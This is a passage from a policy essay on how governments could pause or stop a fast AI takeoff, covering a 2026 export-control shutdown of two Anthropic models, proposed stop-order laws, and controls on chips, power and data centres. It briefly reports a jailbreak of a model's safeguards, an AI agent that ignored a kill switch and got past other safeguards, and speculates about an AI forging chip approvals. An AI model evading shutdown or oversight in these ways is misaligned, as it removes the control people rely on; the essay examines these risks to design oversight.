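The proposal would work best in a takeoff lasting many months or a few years, which the author considers most likely. The author concedes that it wouldn't help if takeoff took days or weeks, though countries could agree in advance to begin the pause as soon as the panel announced its decision. Such a pause would stretch an eight-week takeoff to about twelve weeks. The conference that wrote the United Nations Charter took two months in 1945, even though the major powers had prepared a draft the year before, and the US Senate needed another month to approve it. A one-month convention would therefore have to start from nearly finished treaties.

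The note also suggests that AI researchers could refuse to work after the threshold unless the government kept its word. This threat would be losing force by then, since the threshold would come just as AI was becoming able to replace the researchers. A commenter on the note raises another form of time inconsistency. Governments that don't believe in an intelligence explosion might commit to a great deal because they never expect to have to keep their promises.

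### Five questions to ask about any commitment

A reader can judge a new promise by asking five questions. Can people measure the event that triggers it? Who decides that the event has happened? Can outsiders check? What are the consequences of breaking the promise? And what happens to rivals who never made it?

| Commitment | Measurable trigger | Who decides | Outside check | Cost of breach | Rivals who made no promise |
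|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-exchange halt | Yes, a 7% fall | Nobody needs to | Anyone can see the index | Penalties from the regulator | None among US exchanges |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Partly | Anthropic | METR, by invitation | Mostly reputation | Carry on |
| Seoul commitments | Each company chooses | Each company | Not required | Reputation | Carry on |
| White House accord | None | Each company | An outside auditor | Reputation | Carry on |
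| 1984 hammers | Yes, a date | Nobody needs to | Anyone can see whether a rule exists | Legal penalties | None in the US |
| One-month pause | Partly | A panel of experts | Needed for foreign participants | Not specified | Gain up to a month |

An advance commitment should give the decision to someone who can resist pressure to carry on. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, Observer reports, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The trust may not be an independent check, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Many founders and employees own shares that a long pause could make less valuable.

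An outside check is more useful if the public can see the evidence. Anthropic kept most of METR's strongest evidence out of the published report, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators could then check the evidence, and competitors would not see it as long as Congress kept it secret.

Rivals are the hardest problem for a company acting alone. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model can help build its successor, not the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. A company could instead promise to wait 60 days if every developer with a comparable model did the same. This promise would be easier to keep because the company would lose nothing if the others refused. However, the companies would need a way to verify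 how rivals were using their chips, and if none of them waited, none would have broken the promise.

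## What can existing authorities do within days?

A developer that breaks its promise to pause will carry on unless someone with legal power stops it. A fast takeoff would leave no time to create that power, so a standing authority would have to intervene. This is an existing body with the legal power, staff and information to act without new legislation. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to get two frontier models withdrawn in one evening.

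### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix security flaws.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer within hours.

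Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The shutdown came less than 24 hours after Amazon's complaint, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. Before the shutdown, officials had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

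Lifting the order took much longer. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he removed the remaining restrictions on both models. Lutnick signed the letters, but Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was convincing White House officials that the safeguards would be harder to get round. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to future models.

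The government needed about a day to impose the order and 18 days to lift it. Only three such episodes would fit one after another in an eight-week takeoff.

### Was the evidence good enough?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled a cyber weapon to work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code.

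Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so other researchers could check at least part of its claim. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the information was much more useful to defenders, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

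Officials had about a day to judge whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent two weeks on the same question. A short suspension while they checked could have been reasonable even if the danger turned out to be small. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be for a government to act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find.

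### Could export law reach a chatbot?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce can send one without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The letter relied on two powers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second power is an odd basis for the order, because the order also covered people from Britain and Canada.

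The main legal doubt is whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. The user gets answers, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the company's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

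Commerce could argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a good counterargument that engineers can also, with effort, work out source code from finished software, yet showing that software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein considers it at least plausible.

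A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. The order's doubtful legal basis did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before disputing it. A developer in the middle of a takeoff would have far more to lose and might ask a judge to suspend such an order instead of complying first. Getting a suspension could be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

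### Was it a punishment?

Anthropic had reason to suspect a motive other than security. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company's relationship with the government had broken down earlier in the year, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and Anthropic sued. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

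Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Fortune, 2026). Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release widely (Fortune, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

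The government also targeted OpenAI, but the White House only asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Sam Altman still objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The public evidence fits either motive, largely because Lutnick did not have to give reasons.

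### What the order left running

The order barred foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using the models, but US citizens and permanent residents could legally keep using them in the company's own research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic cut off the foreign nationals' access. The company promised only to disable the models for customers, and it has not published a record of what the remaining staff did with them during those 18 days.

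Rozenshtein warned that a control that covers foreign staff could lock out researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, four days before he lifted the rest, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

Export controls regulate who gets a technology, so they are a poor tool for stopping a company from using its own. A software-driven takeoff could have continued during the suspension. Anthropic might have had more chips free for research because it had fewer customers to serve. A similar order during a takeoff would slow the work mainly by removing foreign researchers, who would matter less as AI took over their jobs.

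### A bank and an airliner

Other regulators have stopped dangerous activities within days using powers designed for the purpose. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and were waiting to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). By Sunday evening, federal officials had agreed to protect every deposit, including those above the usual $250,000 insurance limit, and customers could get their money on Monday.

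The officials didn't have to ask Congress, because a 1991 law let them exceed the usual limit if a bank's failure threatened the whole system. The FDIC had also dealt with more than 500 failed banks since 2008. Shareholders could not get their bank back, but the FDIC kept the business running and sold most of it about two weeks later.

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how much a fast regulatory response depends on information. The aircraft's second fatal crash, in Ethiopia, happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link with an earlier crash in Indonesia. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

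In both cases the officials already had the legal power, knew how to use it, and could see what was happening. Grounding was also easy to reverse, since the planes could fly again once Boeing had fixed them. That made it easier to act before investigators had proved the cause.

Neither regulator was quick if we count from the first warning. The FAA grounded the aircraft 135 days after the Indonesian crash, which killed 189 people. The Federal Reserve later found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and hadn't pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed. Officials who can act in three days may still wait months for a second disaster before they do, and in a takeoff there may not be a second disaster to respond to.

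Regulators also had information from outside the companies, because satellites tracked the planes whether or not Boeing cooperated. An AI model doing research inside a data centre leaves no similar public record.

### How do the AI bodies compare?

Three public bodies specialise in the most capable models.

| Body | Resources | Power to stop a model | Information from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
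| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market | Can demand documents and access for testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | None | Voluntary |
| US testing centre | About $10 million a year | None of its own | Voluntary |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model and then require changes, and it may discuss those changes with the developer first. This process is more likely to take months than days. Removing a model from the European market would also do little to stop a company from using it in California.

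The British institute probably has the most practice at testing, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But it depends on companies to give it access, and if it found something alarming, it could only warn them and the government.

The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has been renamed twice. Kornbluh objects that its testing is voluntary and secret. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports, so one cabinet secretary oversees both the people who test models and those who can restrict them. In June the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to understand, unless officials acted before hearing from their own experts or knew something they haven't disclosed.

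None of the three can see in real time what developers do with their internal models, and none has publicly practised a shutdown, though an exercise would be cheap. Officials could choose a model, ask the developer to take it offline everywhere, including internally, and measure how long that takes.

### The stop powers now on offer

Several proposals would give an American authority a clearer power to stop a model.

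| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Only for an imminent risk of great harm |
| FRONTIER Act | A court, at a state or federal attorney general's request | Mainly covers public release |
| Lieu and Moran's off-switch bill | The Department of Homeland Security | Leaves out models a company keeps to itself |
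| Expert report for Governor Newsom | The state of California | Needs a state law |
| Agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The agency itself | Congress would have to create it |

The AEGIS Act would let the government block internal use as well as release, which is an advantage in a takeoff. An outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge in Washington, DC, for a suspension. If the evaluator used all 72 hours, Commerce took four days to prepare its case and the judge took three to decide, the model would be suspended ten days after the assessment ended. If the assessment took eleven weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, the order would arrive after an eight-week takeoff had ended.

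According to CNA, the draft also recognises only three sources of danger: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. A company whose AI improved a hundredfold in a month but stayed under its control would not obviously meet the test, even though the company might soon become more powerful than the government.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the FRONTIER Act more simply, as a power to halt deployment of dangerous models. The act doesn't require the same list of catastrophes as Anthropic's draft, which may be one reason Charlie Bullock considers Anthropic's version weaker. Letting attorneys general go to court would help if the president didn't want to act.

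A stop order works only if the developer can shut the model down, so Lieu and Moran's bill would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. The experts who advised Governor Newsom would make developers prove that the switch works, and would let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Such proof is useful because a switch can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent ignored a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually.

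Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas has proposed an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut immediately, before holding a hearing. In March 1987 the commission learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut about a week later. The plant stayed closed for two years. Like a licensing authority, an AI agency with the same power could act before an accident, but it could also stop work it had already approved.

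### Who would control the switch?

A government that can stop a dangerous model overnight can also use that power against a company the president dislikes. An 18-day suspension would cover about a third of an eight-week takeoff. If it stopped internal research at one developer while a rival carried on, the government could decide which company finished first without saying so. Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about licensing, but emergency orders are easier to misuse because officials can issue them before anybody sees the evidence.

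Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had. Some officials seem to value it for that reason. In October the Pentagon's technology chief argued that export controls can rein in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asks whether the government now has a kill switch whenever someone reports a flaw.

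An independent agency would offer less protection than it once did because, as Kornbluh points out, the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will. A president could therefore replace a regulator who refused to target a critic or who tried to stop a friend's company.

Anthropic proposes requiring a judge's approval first, which is a strong protection against abuse but would delay an order by days when the danger may be growing fastest. A better compromise would be to let an order take effect at once and expire after three days unless a judge confirms it. A mistaken order would then last for about 5% of an eight-week takeoff. Officials would have to give written reasons and apply a published threshold to every developer, and the law would need to stop them from reissuing the same order. The judge would still need technical help, since three days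 is very little time to learn how a model works.

Judicial review works only against orders the government has issued. If officials stopped three companies for good reasons but ignored the same danger at a fourth, a judge could find all three orders lawful, and the fourth company would still gain an advantage over the others. Someone other than those officials would need the right to bring a case against it. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general that right for public releases, but a favoured company could avoid such a case by using its model only internally.

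## Can control of chips, power and data centres act at takeoff speed?

A developer can keep its best model inside the company, but it still needs chips, electricity and a building to run the model. A government that controlled these could slow or stop automated research without understanding the model. Some of these controls would work within minutes, but governments have so far relied mainly on ones that would take years.

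### Why are chips easier to control than software?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of why governments might govern AI through its hardware. It compared chips with the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anybody who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, but they can't measure talent in the same way.

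Only a few companies can supply the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect AI developers around the world.

Some of these advantages have weakened since 2024. President Biden had ordered companies to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters of chips, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Google and Amazon now supply leading developers with chips of their own design, although TSMC makes those too. China is also building up its own chip industry.

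The most important change for a fast takeoff is that AI now does much of the research at leading companies, which could speed up improvements in algorithms. Sastry and colleagues had already listed better algorithms as a limit on what hardware controls can achieve.

### How soon would each control work?

| Control | Time to take effect | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a grid connection or building permit | Years | Future data centres |
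| Requiring new security features in chips | Years | Chips made afterwards |
| Stopping chip deliveries | Months | Growth in computing power |
| Cutting the power to a site | Minutes, or days if it has generators | Everything on the site |
| Pausing particular jobs | Minutes to hours | Only the chosen jobs |

These times assume that somebody already has the legal power to act. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said a large new data centre in Northern Virginia could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Refusing a connection today would have no effect on a takeoff that began next month. Permits and export controls matter before a takeoff, because they help determine which companies and countries have enough chips to start one.

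### What would twelve weeks without new chips do?

A software-driven intelligence explosion runs on chips already working in data centres. If a developer doubles its stock of chips every year and a government stops all deliveries for twelve weeks, the developer ends up with about 15% fewer chips than it had planned, but it keeps every chip it already had.

Its software keeps improving in the meantime. In a worked example from Chan and colleagues, software quality at first doubles in 4.5 months. At that rate, it would improve by about 53% in twelve weeks, and the same chips could run about 53% more automated researchers.

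| After twelve weeks | Chips | Software quality | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue | +17% | +53% | +80% |
| Deliveries stop | No change | +53% | +53% |

The table leaves out the small extra boost to software that more chips would provide. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, it would make up for the missing chips in about a month, or in about three days once research was ten times as fast. The 4.5-month figure is uncertain, but even if quality doubled only once a year, it would improve by 17% in twelve weeks, just enough to replace the missing chips.

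Stopping deliveries would matter more in a slower takeoff. After 17 months without deliveries, the developer would have only about 37% of the chips it had planned to have by then. Some critics of fast-takeoff arguments also think a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research much more than this calculation implies.

### Can export controls keep a rival behind?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. If a Chinese developer had the same software as an American one but a fifth of the chips, it could run only a fifth as many automated researchers. If it doubled its stock of chips every year, it would need about 2.3 years to reach the American company's current number. Export controls do not slow the American company, which can buy as many chips as it likes for use at home.

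American policy has changed too often for anyone to count on such a gap. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on another way Chinese developers had used restricted chips, which was to rent them in data centres outside China.

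Congress has been stricter than the White House on chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee voted 42–2 in January for a bill that would require export licences for powerful chips, ban sales of the most powerful ones to certain countries and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed it. A revised version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stronger controls, and he thinks such controls would help the United States if it ever wanted to negotiate an AI treaty with China.

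Smugglers have found ways round the controls. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the scheme allegedly involved $2.5 billion in sales, and at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. The men allegedly set up dummy servers in Supermicro boxes to fool inspectors after the real ones had left. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* describes an earlier case in which a network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional brand.

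Even so, licensed sales could matter more than smuggling. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 63,000 chips, or 7% of the number Commerce had approved for sale by May. The amount of smuggling is unknown, but Senator Mike Rounds's office has cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks that each handled deals worth over $100 million, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

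Enforcement is also slow. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list the same month. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission.

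On 23 November 2026, the department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to listed firms. That was about 17 months after the inspection, or nine times the length of an eight-week takeoff. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it. They have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

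A bill that the Senate passed in May would reward people who report smuggling with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Officials would have up to 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report, so an eight-week (56-day) takeoff could be over before an investigation began.

### Would it help to know where the chips are?

A government could detect smuggling sooner if chips reported their location. One method is to time a signal sent from a computer in a known place to the chip and back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from that computer.

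The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed 42–0 in March, would require some check on whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The committee chose not to make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory, to limit the burden on companies, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead.

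The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. The company has since announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are, which suggests that some form of checking is practical.

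Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections could give smugglers time to move the evidence, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. Rehman also objects to the timetable in the committee's text, which lets Commerce wait up to a year after the bill becomes law before requiring any checks.

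A more basic limitation is that the bill covers only chips that go abroad, so it wouldn't apply to chips used in a takeoff in the United States. A location check also can't show what a chip is doing. It could confirm that 100,000 chips were still in the right building while they were training an unapproved model.

### Could a government switch off the power?

Texas has prepared to disconnect data centres quickly, though to manage power shortages rather than AI. During a winter storm in February 2021 the state ran short of electricity, and utilities cut off millions of homes. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect after 2025. Before they connect, they must have equipment and procedures that let their utility reduce or cut off their power when the grid operator orders it in an emergency.

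The law gives Texas no power to disconnect a site because of what its chips are doing. Similarly, a 2015 federal law lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders only after the president declares that a cyberattack, a physical attack or a solar storm threatens the grid. An AI system that attacked the grid might trigger these powers, but a company quietly automating its research would not. Legislators could add an AI emergency as a second trigger to a law like Texas's, and the sites it covers would already have the equipment needed to disconnect them.

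Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not stop its chips. Its batteries would take over immediately, and many data centres also have diesel generators with fuel for a day or more. Some AI developers also generate electricity on site with gas turbines. A shutdown order would therefore have to cover generators and fuel as well as the grid connection, and officials might have to visit the site to enforce it.

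Cutting power to a data centre would also stop the work of everyone else using it. A partial failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries, though Amazon hadn't lost a whole site. Many of the largest AI data centres serve a single developer, which reduces this problem. Developers also regularly save the progress of long training runs, so in a mistaken shutdown they might lose hours of completed work plus the time they were offline.

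### Could operators pause only the research?

Scheduling software in a data centre decides which jobs run on which chips, so an operator can use it to stop one job and leave the others running. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work with operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads. A pause like this would harm other customers much less than a power cut, and officials could end it just as quickly.

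A data centre operator would first have to know which computing jobs to stop. A cloud company knows who is renting its chips but often not what they are doing, because customers want to keep their models and data private. If a developer runs its own data centre, the government would be relying on that developer to stop its own work.

Automated research can also look like ordinary business. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which produces a recognisable pattern. But much of automated research consists of running copies of a finished model, and a developer does the same thing when it answers customers' questions. Officials could require developers to keep automated research on designated chips. They could then pause those chips without identifying individual jobs, but inspectors would have to check that no research was running elsewhere.

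### Can inspectors check what chips are doing?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of check into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and that the developer is doing no undeclared work on known or hidden chips. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
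|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they have run | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
| Sensors | Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Could fit existing chips, but needs development |
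| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple |
| Intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Already in use |

Inspectors would combine sensors with spot checks. The developer would declare what its chips did, and inspectors would repeat a small sample of the work on computers they trust. If the results match and the declared work accounts for the electricity used, the developer could have run little else.

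Baker and colleagues expect that people could evade the technical methods until researchers solve several problems. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but whether they work depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are. Automation would weaken these methods, because a company that needed only ten people for its research would have few potential whistleblowers.

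Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. A system that detects and responds to AI emergencies would be needed most in a takeoff, but they rate its feasibility as only "maybe" even after five years.

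In a July open letter, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. tomsmilton quotes the letter in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

### Controls built into the chip

Harack and colleagues also mention licensing systems in which a chip needs remote approval to unlock its full capabilities. If the approval expired every week, a regulator could restrict the chips within seven days by not renewing it. The regulator would not have to find the data centre or persuade its operator to cooperate.

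Designers would need time to develop such a feature, and manufacturers would need time to produce it. The new chips would then take years to replace the old ones. If every new chip had the feature and a developer doubled its stock each year without retiring any chips, half its stock would have the feature after one year and three quarters after two.

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. The objection is serious because an attacker who gained control of the approval system could shut down data centres worldwide. A skilled AI agent might also forge the approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse by a single government harder. In a takeoff, those parties would need to be on call at all times.

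### Which chips would an order miss?

Leading developers spread their work over many sites. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a pause would have to reach all three companies at about the same time. Pausing work at data centres in other countries would be harder still, because although the US government could order an American developer to stop using them, only the local authorities could cut their power.

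Developers may also find it easier to spread AI work across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Automated research could be easier to spread out than training, because separate copies of a model can work on separate experiments.

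An order to pause AI chips could slow a takeoff considerably even if it missed some of them. In Chan and colleagues' equation, progress depends on the size of the automated workforce raised to the power 1.40, so pausing 80% of the chips doing research would cut the pace to about a tenth. A company doing research at ten times its starting pace would return to roughly that starting pace.

The company could undo much of this by moving chips from its customers to its research. Suppose it has a million chips and uses half to serve customers and half for research. If officials paused only the research chips, the company could stop serving customers and use the other 500,000 chips to continue its research at full speed. Officials would have to limit the use of all its chips or watch closely for a sudden switch.

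Officials couldn't improvise such an order during a takeoff. They would need an up-to-date list of sites and operators, and a law that lets them order a pause and protects operators who comply from customer lawsuits. Export law, which officials used against Anthropic in June, would be a poor substitute. With a suitable law and regular practice, a pause might take only hours, but without them a cloud company would probably consult its lawyers before acting on an urgent call from Washington.

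## Do fast-takeoff arguments underrate slower social forces?

Some critics expect takeoff to last about ten years, in which case governments would have little need to pause a data centre within hours. Others accept that AI may improve quickly inside a laboratory but think it will change the outside world slowly, leaving time for ordinary regulation. Critics can also point to investors, suppliers, customers and staff, who can put pressure on a company without waiting for a legislature.

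### Will takeoff really be that fast?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, that no intelligence explosion was imminent. According to the blog's summary, his reasons were that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

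METR's November assessment makes Naam's claim about acceleration out of date, at least for Anthropic. He could hardly have known this, since the result depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. His point about short tasks still largely holds, because staff told METR that they gained mainly from using AI as an assistant.

**Diminishing returns.** Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see a similar pattern in AI. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it requires more research spending than the last, and their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

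METR measured how fast AI is progressing, not how much research effort each improvement takes, so its results don't supersede this evidence. But even if each improvement takes more effort than the last, a company can still speed up if its total research effort grows faster than the effort needed per improvement. Chan and colleagues use estimates of returns to research effort that already account for ideas getting harder to find, and the central values are still above 1.

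The evidence from other industries is also disputed. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Fort and coauthors examined more than four decades of data on businesses and found that, if anything, firms were getting more ideas per dollar of research. But the study relies partly on patents, and a firm can file more patents without making more progress.

**Compute for experiments.** An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for its experiments to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce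 chips, for example by designing smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits research however many researchers there are.

They got two contradictory answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace chips. When they counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, σ was about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, but the leading models had grown so quickly that a nearly full-sized experiment had become more expensive.

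If the second answer is right, a software-driven explosion could happen only if proportional improvements got easier to find as software improved. But then human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

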